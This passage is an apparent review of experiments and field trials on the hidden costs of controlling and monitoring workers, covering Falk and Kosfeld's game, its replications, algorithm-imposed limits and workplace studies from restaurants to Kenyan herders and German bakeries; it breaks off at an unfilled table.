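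Agents probably didn't see it that way. The economists Uzi Segal and Joel Sobel define kindness more simply, by the best payoff that the principal leaves open to the agent. Leaving him free is then always kinder, because he can keep all 120 points. Von Siemens rightly objects that this definition ignores what agents go on to do. But a principal who leaves an agent free risks getting nothing, and the agent may well feel that he owes her something for taking that risk, however much he ends up keeping.

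In every version of the reciprocity explanation, the agent repays freedom as a kindness, whereas in the theories of Sliwka and of Ellingsen and Johannesson he responds to what he learns from the principal's choice. If reciprocity is the reason, his reaction should persist even after he knows the principal and his fellow agents well and has little left to learn from her choice.

### Guilt and the loss of freedom

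Schnedler and Vadovic suggested that agents may feel guilty about giving a principal less than she expects. If principals who impose a minimum expect less, agents can give them less without feeling guilty. Principals in Zurich who restricted their agents did expect less than the others. Agents may also expect people to give less when there is a minimum. When Danilov and Sliwka asked agents what others would give to informed principals, they guessed 20.3 points without a minimum and 16.6 with one.

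Von Siemens observes that guilt would lead restricted agents to give more if everyone expected more from them. Guilt can explain why agents fulfil a low expectation, but not why people expect less from restricted agents in the first place.

Psychologists who follow Edward Deci and Richard Ryan hold that people have a basic need for autonomy, so any restriction should weaken their motivation, whoever imposes it. The results for minimums that the principal had not chosen count against this. Burdin and colleagues also gave their agents a questionnaire that uses twelve short scenarios to measure how much someone seeks choice and self-direction. Agents with high scores were no more likely than others to give less when restricted. But this was one decision in a session of about 45 minutes, and someone who has to account for every hour of a job for years may mind the loss of freedom much more.

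### When control does less damage

If agents react to what they think control means, they should react less when there is a good reason for imposing it. Schnedler and Vadovic found that the hidden costs disappeared when agents regarded the control as legitimate, according to the summary in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025). A justified minimum removes the same options as an unjustified one, so this result also suggests that agents mainly resent something other than the lost options.

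In *Finding the Cost of Control*, Kessler and Leider (2013) varied how players imposed control. Participants played 20 rounds with changing partners, using the payoffs of the Zurich game and a minimum of only 4. At the start of each round, before learning which of them would be the agent, the two players could make a non-binding agreement that the agent would give 40. In some versions one player could impose the minimum alone, and in others both had to choose it. The players made this choice either before or after learning their roles.

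Control made principals worse off only when the players had agreed on 40 beforehand and the principal, on her own, imposed a minimum that affected only the agent and was too low to obtain much effort. The agent also had to be someone who did not impose minimums when he was the principal. If the players had made no agreement, or if both had chosen the minimum, principals did better with control than without it.

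The role of the agreement is hard to explain with Sliwka's theory. Conformists should be most influenced by the principal when they are unsure what people expect of them, yet control reduced giving when the two players had just agreed on an amount. A simpler explanation is that an agent who has agreed to give 40 is annoyed by a minimum because it shows that the principal doesn't believe him. Control may also have had less effect without an agreement because those agents probably gave less to begin with and so had less to withdraw. Players had 20 rounds to learn how others behaved, so if agents were learning from the principal's choice, the effect of control should have weakened over time. The overall drop in giving therefore favours reciprocity as the explanation, unless it came mostly from the early rounds.

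One way to test Frey's claim that control does more harm between people who are close is to create groups in the laboratory. Masella, Meier and Zahn (2012), in *Incentives and Group Identity*, did this with 128 students in Mannheim. They divided the students into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Members of each group then discussed quiz questions by online chat and competed against the other group for a prize of €8 each. Afterwards each agent played a version of Falk and Kosfeld's game twice, once with a principal from his own group and once with one from the other. He had 24 points, the experimenters tripled whatever he gave, and the principal could require him to give at least 1.

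Agents gave more to members of their own group, but the hidden costs of control were about as large within groups as between them. The reasons seem to have differed. Agents did not expect a principal from their own group to restrict them, and gave less when she did. When the principal came from the other group, agents reacted with more hostility than agents who had the same expectations but a principal from their own group. Masella and colleagues asked about expectations only after the agents had chosen, and did not pay for accurate answers, so the evidence on the reasons is weaker than the evidence on the size of the hidden costs. If surprise does matter, an employer who suddenly introduces a restriction may do more harm than one who has always had it.

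Participants in the Mannheim experiment were grouped by their taste in painting, which is a weak form of closeness. Dickinson and Villeval's participants met in person for five minutes, and some of them then reacted badly to heavy monitoring. According to Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, Gerhard Riener and Simon Wiederhold found that even weak control reduced effort between people with social ties. Both studies fit Frey's claim better than the Mannheim experiment does. But Masella and colleagues point out that people who meet also lose their anonymity, which could change their behaviour even if they felt no closer. Dickinson and Villeval also studied monitoring rather than restriction.

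### When an algorithm decides

An algorithm's restriction takes away an agent's options without reflecting a low opinion of him. If agents mainly resent the principal's distrust, they should mind such a restriction less. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling tested this in an online experiment at the Vienna University of Economics and Business with 244 pairs of participants, almost all of them students.

The agent had 90 seconds to move up to 50 on-screen sliders exactly to their midpoints. He and the principal each earned 12 points for every slider he placed correctly. They stayed together for five rounds. In a round with control, the agent earned nothing unless he placed a minimum of 4, 13 or 26 sliders, depending on the group, but the principal still earned 12 points for each one. In some pairs, the principal decided before each round whether to apply the minimum. In others, an algorithm decided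 at random, though the experimenters did not tell participants how it worked.

Dorner and Fellner-Röhling predicted that agents would do less under control, especially when a person imposed it. Neither prediction was correct. In the first round, which they had chosen in advance for their main test, control had no detectable effect, regardless of whether a person or an algorithm imposed it or how high the minimum was. When they pooled all five rounds, agents restricted by a human principal placed more sliders than agents whose principal had left them free. Control by the algorithm still had no detectable effect (p = 0.70). The difference between the effects of human and algorithmic control was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058).

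The better performance under human control is the opposite of crowding out, but it comes from lower output among unrestricted agents, not unusual effort among restricted ones. Restricted agents did equally well whether a person or the algorithm had restricted them (p = 0.94). Agents whose principal had chosen not to restrict them placed fewer sliders than those the algorithm had left unrestricted (p = 0.055). Surprisingly, agents did not repay principals for trusting them, although agents in Massachusetts apparently did.

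The result also depends on the later rounds. There was no effect in the first round, when principals knew nothing about their partners. In later rounds, principals may have decided whether to impose control partly in response to how their partners had already worked.

A more important difference is that agents in Vienna lost points by retaliating. An agent in Zurich who held back 10 points kept them, while an agent in Vienna who left a slider unplaced deprived both the principal and himself of 12 points. Even a selfish agent in Vienna therefore had good reason to work hard, and agents placed 28 sliders on average, above the highest minimum. There was little shirking for control to correct, and agents who resented control could not work less without losing points. This makes the experiment a weak test of whether control destroys goodwill, though it resembles many jobs in which people are paid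 by the piece.

Agents' answers to follow-up questions look much more like crowding out than their effort does. On a five-point scale, agents with a human principal rated their motivation at 3.4 when controlled and 4.0 when not. Agents under the algorithm gave 3.8 in both cases. Agents also rated control by a person as less benevolent than control by the algorithm (51 against 58 out of 100). They apparently resented human control but worked just as hard, which is a reason not to treat complaints about control as evidence of lost output.

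The resentment could still have hurt the principal later. After the five rounds, each agent received 100 points and could send any part of them to the same principal. The experimenters tripled the points sent, and the principal decided how many to return. Agents sent 56% of their points on average. Control did not significantly change the amount, but agents who had been under control were less likely to send anything. The effect was about as strong among agents restricted by the algorithm, whose principals had decided nothing, so it can't simply be retaliation. Perhaps agents came to associate the principal with an unpleasant arrangement. When Dorner and Fellner-Röhling looked at men and women separately, human control reduced the willingness to trust only among men, and the algorithm had a smaller effect. The sample included only 79 men, so another study would need to confirm this.

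In a laboratory experiment by Christina Strobel, which Dorner and Fellner-Röhling describe, employees chose higher effort when a human manager set the threshold for a bonus than when an automated process did. This suggests that automation can reduce effort, although restricted agents in Vienna performed equally well under a person and under the algorithm. The results may differ because Strobel's employees picked a costly effort level instead of doing a real task. The algorithm in Vienna could cost an agent only one round's pay, and software that can fire someone for reasons they cannot discover may provoke a stronger reaction.

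### Punishment or reward

Agents in these games respond mainly to the principal's decision, and much less to the restriction itself. That leaves reciprocity, esteem and guilt as explanations, with conformism playing at most a small part. The experiments were not designed to separate these motives, but Kessler and Leider found that the agents who reacted badly to control were people who did not impose it as principals. This goes against von Siemens's model, in which reciprocal people resent control as agents but are at least as likely as selfish people to impose it as principals, because they hate to see their kindness go unreturned. It fits better with Ellingsen and Johannesson's view that leaving an agent free is a sign of a generous principal, or with the ordinary idea that people avoid doing to others what they would resent themselves.

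Whether agents punish control or reward its absence seems to vary between groups. Agents in Zurich appeared to punish control, while those in Massachusetts appeared to reward its absence. When the third party decided whether to restrict them, 55% of the Massachusetts agents gave less when free than when restricted, and most of these gave nothing or almost nothing when free. When the principal decided, 37% gave less when free. Burdin and colleagues conclude that waiving control makes agents more generous, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). In Vienna, where agents had to give up their own pay to punish anyone, they neither punished control nor rewarded its absence.

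A principal choosing between freedom and control loses the same amount by restricting agents whether they punish restriction or reward trust. The difference matters when someone else could make the decision for her. In Zurich, agents gave most when the rules set a minimum, so she would have done best to have someone else impose it. In Massachusetts, they gave most when the principal could have restricted them and didn't, so she did best by keeping that power and not using it.

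## What happened when the experiment was repeated

Economists have repeated Falk and Kosfeld's game several times. In the most thorough attempt, *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011) ran it four times with 476 students in Jena, in eastern Germany, and Trento, in northern Italy. Each repetition had one group with a minimum of 5 and one with a minimum of 10. They found hidden costs in three of the four repetitions, but those costs significantly outweighed the benefits of control in only one of the eight groups.

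### Four repetitions in Jena and Trento

An earlier version, *Hidden Costs of Control* (Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2010), describes the first three repetitions in detail. Kosfeld supplied the original software, instructions and questionnaires, so the procedure stayed close to the one in Zurich. The team left out the minimum of 20 because control had caused no clear loss at that level even in the original experiment.

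The first repetition used 118 students in Jena from a balanced mix of fields of study. The second used 116 students in Trento, more than half of whom were studying business or economics. To test whether field of study mattered, the team ran the third in Jena with 130 students whose mix of fields was similar to Trento's. The published version added a fourth repetition with 112 more students.

The table shows the average effort lost when the principal imposed the minimum. A negative number means that control raised effort.

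| Sample | Minimum of 5 | Minimum of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich (original) | 12.9 | 5.5 |
| Jena, mixed subjects | 2.8 | −0.8 |
| Trento, mostly economists | −0.9 | −3.0 |
| Jena, mostly economists | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Average of all four repetitions | 2.6 | −0.3 |

The last row is an average calculated from the paper's tables, with each repetition weighted by its number of agents. Leaving out the fourth repetition changes little, giving averages of 2.4 and −0.5. The only statistically significant net loss was the 5.0 in Jena. The gain of 3.0 in Trento was also significant, but only just (p = 0.046).

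Each figure for a single repetition comes from only about 30 agents. If reactions varied as much as they did in Zurich, the margin of error would be about 7 points for the minimum of 5 and 4 points for the minimum of 10, so no single repetition could rule out a moderate loss. One agent could also change a result. An agent in Trento gave 40 when restricted and nothing when free, which was probably a typing error. Without that agent, the gain of 0.9 becomes a loss of 0.6, and the hidden costs in that group become statistically significant.

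Together, the four repetitions had nearly 120 agents at each minimum, which cuts the margins to roughly 3.5 and 2 points. That is enough to show that control did less damage in Jena and Trento than in Zurich, but not to rule out some damage from a minimum of 5.

### Less goodwill to lose

Fewer agents reacted badly to control than in Zurich. When the minimum was 5, the agents who did react badly also cut their effort by less than their Zurich counterparts.

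| Sample | Gave less (minimum of 5) | Average cut | Gave less (minimum of 10) | Average cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich | 64% | 21.8 | 57% | 13.6 |
| Jena, mixed subjects | 40% | 10.0 | 28% | 16.5 |
| Trento | 29% | 9.9 | 23% | 10.3 |
| Jena, mostly economists | 41% | 15.3 | 45% | 12.7 |

Many agents in Jena and Trento would not have given more than the minimum anyway, so they had no effort to withdraw. With a minimum of 10, free agents in the first Jena repetition gave 13.8 points on average, compared with 23.0 in Zurich. In the three repetitions that Ploner and colleagues describe, only about 44 of the 92 agents in the groups with a minimum of 10 could have cut their effort, and 30 of them did. In Zurich, 41 of the 49 who could did so. Among agents who could cut their effort, resentment was somewhat rarer than in Zurich, but the larger difference is that there were fewer such agents.

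In the first Jena repetition, with a minimum of 10, control-averse agents lowered the average amount given across the group by 4.6 points, compared with 7.7 in Zurich. Agents who gave more under the minimum raised it by 5.4 points, compared with 2.3 in Zurich. The minimum therefore produced a small net gain in Jena and a net loss in Zurich. About half of that difference came from weaker hidden costs in Jena, and the other half came from a stronger disciplining effect on agents who would otherwise have given little or nothing.

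Principals seem to have anticipated how agents would respond to control. In Zurich, 29% imposed the minimum of 10, compared with 83% in the first Jena repetition, 77% in Trento and 64% in the third repetition. Control was a sensible choice for most principals in the repetitions, since it did not lower their average income and made it more predictable. In the third repetition, principals who imposed the minimum earned slightly less, though the difference could have been due to chance.

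### Why Zurich was different

Referees who read about the first repetition suggested that students in formerly communist East Germany might be more comfortable with authority than students in Switzerland. They pointed to the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, in which East Germany has a low score for self-expression. Italy's score is more than twice East Germany's, though only about a third of Switzerland's, so on this theory students in Trento should have resented control more than students in Jena. They resented it less. (A later comparison of East and West Germans tested the idea more directly.)

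Students' field of study does not explain the gap either. In Jena, a group made up mostly of economics students reacted more strongly to control than a mixed group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ploner and colleagues could not get information on the mix of students in Zurich, so they could not check whether it was unusual.

Another difference was the guaranteed payment for turning up, worth about €6.50 in Zurich and €2.50 in Jena. People might be more generous with their points if they already have some money. Ploner and colleagues doubt that this mattered, since Schnedler and Vadovic paid €4 in Mannheim and got results like those in Jena.

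In 2010 the team concluded that the original findings came from the characteristics of the Zurich participants. They reached this conclusion mostly by ruling out other explanations, and they did not identify the characteristics. The conclusion also has to fit with an experiment by Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, cited by Ploner and colleagues, that also used students in Zurich. In that experiment, giving employees discretion paid off only if employers could take account of the employees' past behaviour. So Zurich students may be unusually sensitive to trust, but not in every setting.

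### What people say about control at work

Falk and Kosfeld had also asked 403 people to imagine five situations at work. In one version of each situation, the employer trusted the employee, and in the other, the employer checked on or restricted them. Participants saw one version of each and rated how motivated they would feel on a five-point scale. Falk and Kosfeld took the answers as evidence that their laboratory results carry over to everyday workplaces.

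Ploner and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to their own participants after the game. The table shows how many of the 364 students in the first three repetitions rated their motivation as high or very high.

| Situation | Controlled | Trusted |
|---|---|---|
| The manager rechecks cash registers that you have checked honestly, or accepts your report | 36% | 82% |
| A binding agreement fixes your working hours, or your boss asks you to keep to them | 49% | 77% |
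| A new employer hires you only after confirming your account of yourself, or believes you | 51% | 94% |
| The photocopier room is locked and your boss has the key, or the room is open | 43% | 72% |
| Software lists the websites you visit, or management asks everyone not to browse privately | 40% | 58% |

Motivation was significantly lower with control in all five situations, as in the original study. Even the students in Trento, who gave more under control when playing for money, reported significantly lower motivation in four of the five. Ploner and colleagues found it puzzling that the questionnaire results had replicated so well when the game results had not.

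The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Three of the questionnaire's five descriptions describe the participant as having been honest or intending to obey the rule. Someone like that needs no discipline, so his answer can show a hidden cost of control but never a benefit. The game also includes selfish people, and their response to the minimum kept control from being a mistake in most of the repetitions. Hidden costs appeared in both the game and the questionnaire, but only the game could measure the net effect.

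The questionnaire answers may not predict lost output, for two other reasons. Rechecking the registers, calling a previous employer and recording the websites an employee visits all monitor the employee without restricting what they can do. People who feel less motivated may also still work just as hard, as the agents in Vienna did.

### Playing for imaginary money

Ploner and colleagues suspected that people express more resentment when it has no financial consequences. To test this, they had another 228 students in Jena play the game for a flat fee of €10. They told the students that the decisions were hypothetical but asked them to think carefully about them.

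This time control reduced average effort at both minimums, by 4.6 points with a minimum of 5 and by 7.2 points with a minimum of 10. Both reductions were statistically significant. In the first Jena repetition, where a similar mix of students played for real money, control reduced effort by 2.8 points at the lower minimum and raised it by 0.8 points at the higher one. Principals were also more trusting with imaginary money, and more than half of them chose not to impose a minimum.

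The choices suggest that, when no money is at stake, people exaggerate their generosity at least as much as they exaggerate how much they would resent control. With a minimum of 10, free agents gave an average of 27.8 imaginary points, twice the 13.8 that agents gave when the points were worth money. The share of agents who gave more under the minimum than when free was 21%, down from 59% with real money, so the minimum raised the effort of far fewer people. Among the agents who could have cut their effort, a little under 60% did so, compared with about two thirds when the money was real, though their cuts were larger (20.8 points against 16.5).

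Surveys that ask people how they would respond to control probably make it look worse than it is, even if people describe their resentment accurately. Few people admit that they would do nothing if left alone, so surveys underestimate how much an employer would gain by requiring a minimum level of effort. People may also promise more voluntary effort than they would actually provide.

Ploner and colleagues suggest instead that payment by results may make people think of the game as a market, where restrictions are normal, while a flat fee makes it feel more like a social relationship. If so, hypothetical choices might be a fair guide to how volunteers react to control. But volunteers still give up time and energy, whereas generosity in this version of the game cost players nothing. The simpler explanation is that people are more generous when they don't lose money by it.

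None of this explains the result in Zurich, where the money was real. With a minimum of 5, the loss there was nearly three times as large as with imaginary money in Jena. In both of these experiments, about 4% of agents gave more than 40 points in at least one choice, leaving themselves with less than the principal. Ploner and colleagues read this as a likely sign of confusion, and it almost never happened in their paid repetitions. But too few people did this to account for the Zurich result.

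### From "unsuccessful" to "largely confirm"

The first publication from this project was a 2007 note by Ploner and Ziegelmeyer on the minimum of 10, subtitled "An Unsuccessful Replication Study". They reported hidden costs but called the replication unsuccessful because the costs did not outweigh the benefits and most principals chose to control their agents.

Three years later, with three repetitions completed, Ploner and colleagues wrote that their results "largely conflict" with the original. In the published paper, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues instead "largely confirm the existence of hidden costs of control", but add that the costs are usually too small to undermine economic incentives significantly. The published abstract also drops the conclusion that the Zurich results came from the characteristics of the participants. In *Reactions to (the absence of) control and workplace arrangements*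 (2020), Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, two of the paper's three authors, cite it as a replication of control's adverse effect on many agents. FORRT, which promotes reproducible research and catalogues replications, records the outcome as mixed.

The evidence changed much less than the wording did. Falk and Kosfeld had claimed that many people give less when restricted, and that a principal can therefore lose by restricting them. The 2007 subtitle is a verdict on the second claim, and the 2020 citation is a verdict on the first. The results from Jena and Trento support the first claim, although the people who gave less were a minority in every group that Ploner and colleagues describe. They give little support to the second.

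### Repetitions by other researchers

Schnedler and Vadovic's repetition in Mannheim, with a minimum of 10, came out much like those in Jena and Trento. Among its 33 pairs, 37% of agents gave less when restricted, and the hidden costs were statistically significant. The small net gain from control was not significant (p = 0.38), though 23 of the 33 principals imposed the minimum. Schnedler and Vadovic said they had not expected control to be profitable in this version, which makes it less likely that they set up the game, even unintentionally, in a way that would contradict the original.

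In *What's in a Frame?*, a study of trust and demand effects, Hagemann (2007) also repeated the game with a minimum of 10. Demand effects arise when participants do what they think the experimenter wants. According to Ploner and colleagues, her results agreed with theirs.

Two experiments described earlier had results closer to Zurich's. Imposing a minimum of 10 reduced average effort by 3.7 points in Massachusetts and by about 3 points in Danilov and Sliwka's version. Across these two, Mannheim and the four repetitions in Jena and Trento, the average loss, weighted by number of agents, was about 1.5 points of effort, or 3 points of the principal's income. This figure is rough because the experiments were not identical, but it suggests that imposing a low minimum on a stranger usually reduces the principal's income only slightly, if at all, and that the loss in Zurich was at the high end.

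### In the laboratory and over the internet

Participants in the Jena and Trento repetitions played only once, and Ploner and colleagues thought inexperience might explain some of the variation in their behaviour. When Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer compared the laboratory with the internet, they therefore had people play ten rounds, each with a new partner. They used the payoffs from the office-cleaning example. The 440 participants were students in Jena and Konstanz. Of these, 208 played in a laboratory and 232 played online, usually at home, and neither group knew about the other.

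The instructions described leaving the agent unrestricted as requiring an effort of at least 1, the lowest level available. This wording was meant to avoid suggesting that it was a different kind of choice from requiring at least 2 or 3.

Effort rose with the minimum in both settings. The highest minimum earned principals the most, and they often chose it. Repeated play therefore did not bring back the net loss found in Zurich. However, the payoffs in this game favored control more than those in Zurich, so control would have looked better here even with the Zurich students. In Zurich, a principal who set a minimum of 10 lost 60 points when an agent dropped from the equal split to the minimum and gained 20 from a selfish agent, a ratio of three to one. Here, a principal who set a minimum of 3 lost 46 points in the first case and gained 28 in the second, a ratio of only about 1.6 to one.

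Agents were more control-averse in the laboratory than online, and Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer used this difference to test whether agents punish control or reward its absence. If closeness made agents more inclined to punish, restricted agents should have done less in the laboratory than online. If it made them more inclined to reward, free agents should have done more. Free agents did significantly more in the laboratory, which supports Burdin and colleagues' view that agents reward principals for not using control.

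One unintended difference between the two settings was when participants were paid. Laboratory participants got their money straight away, while online participants had to collect theirs about three days later. If a delay makes money feel less real, the results with imaginary money suggest that online participants should have been more averse to control. They were less averse, so the delay cannot explain the difference and may even have hidden part of it.

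It is harder to say which feature of the internet setting made agents more tolerant, because the experiment changed three things at once. Agents had not seen the other participants, were further away from them, and could get up and do something else whenever they liked. Any of these could have made them react less strongly to having a minimum imposed.

Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer present the comparison as a simple model of working from home, which would imply that employers can control remote staff more tightly with less risk of resentment. But their principals could see exactly how much effort an agent had made in either setting, whereas employers usually see less of what staff do when they work remotely. The experimenters also decided who took part from home. Many remote workers have asked to work from home, and may see permission to do so as a form of trust that strict control would take back.

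## Monitoring and restriction in real workplaces

In most of the games described so far, effort is a single number that the principal can see exactly, and nobody can do less than the minimum. Few jobs are like that. A cleaner decides how many rooms to clean, how thoroughly to clean them, when to turn up and whether to take food that isn't his. His employer can check only some of this and usually has to rely on monitoring backed by pay or the threat of dismissal.

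Control can also do harm by shifting effort from unchecked work to checked work, a problem that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed in 1991. A cleaner who doesn't resent being checked may still neglect the rooms that the owner doesn't inspect, because he spends more of his evening on the others. A cleaner who does resent it can neglect the same rooms in retaliation, without being penalised. Worse performance on unchecked work is therefore weak evidence of resentment unless researchers can rule out a shift of effort.

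### A limit that was easy to get around

The closest workplace counterpart to Falk and Kosfeld's game is a trial that Herz and Zihlmann published in 2024. They hired 693 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short jobs, to extract information from photographs of lacrosse matches. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. For each photograph, a worker said whether it was readable and, if so, entered five details.

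Everyone earned $1 for a first set of 20 pictures, regardless of how well they did the work. Half the workers then did a second set on the same terms. The other half learned that, for the second set, a computer would withhold the dollar from anyone who called more than 8 of the 20 pictures unreadable. Only two pictures in each set were actually unreadable.

Herz and Zihlmann deliberately made this limit weak. A worker who wanted to avoid effort could call every picture readable and type in nonsense. They expected the limit to have almost no disciplining effect, so any change in output would mainly reflect the hidden cost of control. Because the limit was so weak, the trial can't show the net effect of one that an employer would want to use.

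The number of correct pictures fell in both groups on the second set, by 1.5 among restricted workers and by 0.8 among unrestricted workers. The difference of 0.7 pictures is 5.5% of what restricted workers would otherwise have produced. Restricted workers made about one more error each than unrestricted workers. But they wrongly rejected about 0.3 fewer readable pictures, so a manager who tracked only the rejected pictures would have concluded that the limit was working.

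Pictures that workers would previously have skipped may account for some of the new errors, but for at most about a third. A shift of effort is also unconvincing as an explanation, since calling a picture readable takes no effort. Resentment fits better, though Herz and Zihlmann did not measure it. Workers may also have concluded from the limit that the employer cared about skipped pictures and not about accuracy.

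The loss came mainly from workers who had tried hard when nobody required it. Herz and Zihlmann split the workers by how long they had spent on the first set. Output fell by 8.7% in the slower, presumably more motivated half, and did not change significantly in the other half. Time is an imperfect measure of motivation because some people work slowly regardless. Two other measures, whether workers had reopened the instructions and whether they played or watched lacrosse, showed the same pattern less clearly.

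The percentage loss from restriction was also largest on the most demanding pictures. Restricted workers got 20.5% fewer of the hardest third right and 8.3% fewer of the middle third, with no significant change in the easiest third. Because workers solved few of the hardest pictures, the loss was about 0.3 pictures in both the hardest and the middle third. When the pictures are sorted by how long they took, the losses rise more steadily, from 3.0% in the quickest third to 7.2% in the middle third and 12.7% in the slowest. If the laborious tasks in a job are also the most valuable, the average loss of 5.5% understates the damage to the employer.

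The restricted workers included fewer very poor performers and fewer very good ones. The limit may therefore have disciplined a few people, in which case the hidden cost was slightly larger than 5.5%. The hidden cost may also have been larger than usual because the employer introduced the limit halfway through the job. People who know about restrictions when they accept a job may take them less personally.

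In de Rochambeau's trial with truck drivers in Liberia, employers monitored randomly chosen drivers. These drivers worked harder on average, but those who had performed well beforehand did worse.

### Late with the coins

Belot and Schröder (2013), in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, gave workers several ways to let their employer down. They hired 91 students at a German university to identify the value and country of origin of 780 euro coins. Each student took the coins home in four boxes, agreed to return them at an exact time the next day, and could earn €20. Belot and Schröder told some students that one of the boxes would be checked for mistakes. They did not penalise lateness, and had not told any of the students that the coins would be counted.

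| | No checks | Small penalty | Large penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes allowed in the checked box | no limit | 10 | 2 |
| Penalty for exceeding the limit | none | €1 | €15 |
| Average number of mistakes | 10.2 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Average delay in minutes | 0.8 | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| Students who stole coins | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 3 of 31 |

Belot and Schröder report that the large penalty reduced mistakes by 40%. The averages imply a reduction of about a third, but students varied so much that the margin of error on the difference is about 7 mistakes either way, twice the difference. The regression behind the 40% figure assumes far less variation than there was.

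The effect on punctuality is clearer. Both penalties raised the chance of returning the coins late by about 35 percentage points, although most delays were short. Students who faced checks did not report spending significantly longer on the task, and lateness was unrelated to how carefully they had worked. This makes it less likely that they were late because they were being more careful.

Lateness rose equally whether €1 or €15 was at stake, so Belot and Schröder conclude that students were retaliating against distrust rather than the threat to their pay. Being late didn't reduce their pay and caused little guilt, whereas careless work could reduce their pay and theft would have made them feel guilty. (Those who did steal mostly took rare coins, such as a Vatican 50-cent piece that sells for €3.) The students who faced checks could also have been annoyed because they had to come back another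 day for the rest of their pay, while the others received all of it at once.

Monitoring one part of a job does not always worsen performance on the rest. When Duflo and colleagues monitored teachers' attendance in a field trial, they found no sign that the teachers cut back on other parts of their work.

### Catching thieves and false reports

Monitoring works best when it targets plain misconduct. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied software that detects theft by restaurant servers, such as cancelling a sale after pocketing the customer's cash. The software sent managers a weekly report of the most blatant cases. The data covered about two years and 392 restaurants in five American chains.

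The supplier installed the software at different times, following its installation team's travel schedule, so Pierce and colleagues could compare restaurants that already had it with those still waiting. Installation was not randomized, but the comparison is reasonable evidence of the software's effect as long as the schedule had nothing to do with how the restaurants were doing.

Detected theft fell by 22%, or $24 a week per restaurant. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, about 7%. Most of the change came from existing staff behaving differently, although servers with a record of theft also became more likely to leave. Tips rose slightly as a share of the bill, so there is no sign that service got worse.

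Pierce and colleagues suggest that servers who could no longer steal made up the lost income by selling more and earning more tips. But at the usual tip of about 15%, the additional sales would bring in roughly $440 a week in tips, far more than the $24 of theft that stopped. The explanation works only if the software detected just a small fraction of the theft, as managers believed. In that case, part of the increase in revenue may be money that servers used to pocket. The published version, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015), also considers whether servers felt more closely supervised in general or thought the workplace had become fairer.

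The software did not provoke a backlash, probably because honest servers had little reason to take offence at a report that listed only blatant theft, and because a server who retaliated by selling less would have lost tips. The agents in Vienna faced a similar deterrent.

Nagin and colleagues (2002) studied a true experiment at a telephone fundraising company. The company varied the share of calls it audited at some of its call centres, where employees could cheat by reporting donations that nobody had promised. Employees made fewer suspicious calls when the declared audit rate was higher. But a fair number did not cheat even when auditing was lax, apparently because they thought it was wrong. The researchers had no data on sales, so they could not tell whether employees worked less hard in other ways when the company watched them more closely.

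Monitoring can also increase ordinary effort. For *On the incentive effects of monitoring* (2010), Boly ran similar experiments in a Montreal laboratory and among workers in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, who did not know they were in a study. He chose a real task that people might care about doing well. Two forms of monitoring increased effort in both cities, with no significant difference between the two.

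### Phone calls to herders in Kenya

Monitoring may also encourage people by showing them that someone takes an interest in their work. Jensen, Lyons and colleagues (2020), in *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work*, tested this with 113 herders in northern Kenya, who used smartphones to photograph grazing land and record what grew there. They earned 5 to 40 cents per photograph, for up to ten a day. Poor work did not reduce their pay. Their employer had told them they could be fired for it, but never fired anyone.

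Jensen and colleagues randomly divided the herders into three groups. A supervisor phoned 34 of them every five days to say how many photographs they had sent the day before and how many they had marked as showing grass. He gave another 34 the same information by phone and also told them how many photographs were poor and where he disagreed with them about the grass. The remaining 45 got no calls. Pay and the rules on dismissal stayed the same for everyone.

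The more detailed calls reduced herders' blurred or badly angled photographs by more than 70% relative to the average rate. They also reduced faults that the supervisor had not mentioned, such as photographing against the light, by about 4 percentage points from an average of 20%. This is the opposite of what happened with the coins. The simpler calls had no such effect, so contact with a supervisor was not enough by itself.

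The improvement did not extend to reporting grass, except among herders who later said the calls had helped them. The supervisor may have been wrong about some of the photographs, since outside reviewers often disagreed about the grass too. The number of photographs per day that met every standard did not reliably increase either. Even so, Jensen and colleagues estimate that each dollar spent on the calls saved the employer about $1.24.

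The detailed calls gave feedback as well as showing that someone was checking, so the herders might have learned to take better photographs, although that would not easily explain why the benefit faded after the calls stopped. The calls may also have reminded herders that they could lose their jobs. Jensen and colleagues think the calls helped mainly by increasing job satisfaction, because herders felt their work mattered. Herders who got the detailed calls were 11 percentage points less likely to quit early, which supports this view, although very few herders quit in any group.

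The workers on Mechanical Turk got an automatic limit and no comment on their work, whereas the herders heard from someone who had looked at their work. The two trials differ in too many other ways to prove that this was the reason, but their results fit the idea that people respond to what they think control implies about them.

### Removing checklists from bakeries

Most trials add control, but in *Is This Really Kneaded?*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2025) removed some at a German bakery chain. Its 145 stores used 22 different checklists. Workers estimated that they spent more than five hours a week on the checklists, and store managers more than eight.

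Friebel and colleagues asked staff which checklists took a lot of time and did little good. The chain then removed two of these from a randomly chosen half of its stores. One, the operational checklist, required employees to sign every day that they had done things such as making eye contact with customers and smiling. The other, the daily protocol, recorded cash, computer problems, sold-out items and messages for the next shift.

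Their model of the decision is simple. Let *c* be the cost of the time a checklist takes and θ the damage it does through resentment or lost motivation. Problems arise with probability *p* and cost *k* each, and the checklist catches and solves a fraction *m* of them. The gain from removing the checklist is

$$c + \theta - mpk$$

Here θ is the hidden cost of control and *mpk* is its benefit. The trial measures the whole sum, which Herz and Zihlmann's trial could not.

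Over ten months, sales were 2.7% higher in stores without the two checklists (p = 0.07), with a margin of error running from roughly no gain to a gain of 5% to 6%. Undercover shoppers scored these stores about the same as the others, and losses from waste and theft did not change significantly. Overall staff turnover did not change, but four managers quit in the stores without the checklists, compared with ten in the stores that kept them. Untrained workers became somewhat more likely to leave, perhaps because they had relied on the checklists for guidance.

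Before the trial, Friebel and colleagues asked the chain's 15 regional managers to predict in which stores the change would work, and their predictions were remarkably accurate.

| Regional manager's prediction | Change in sales | Store managers who quit, with checklists | Store managers who quit, without |
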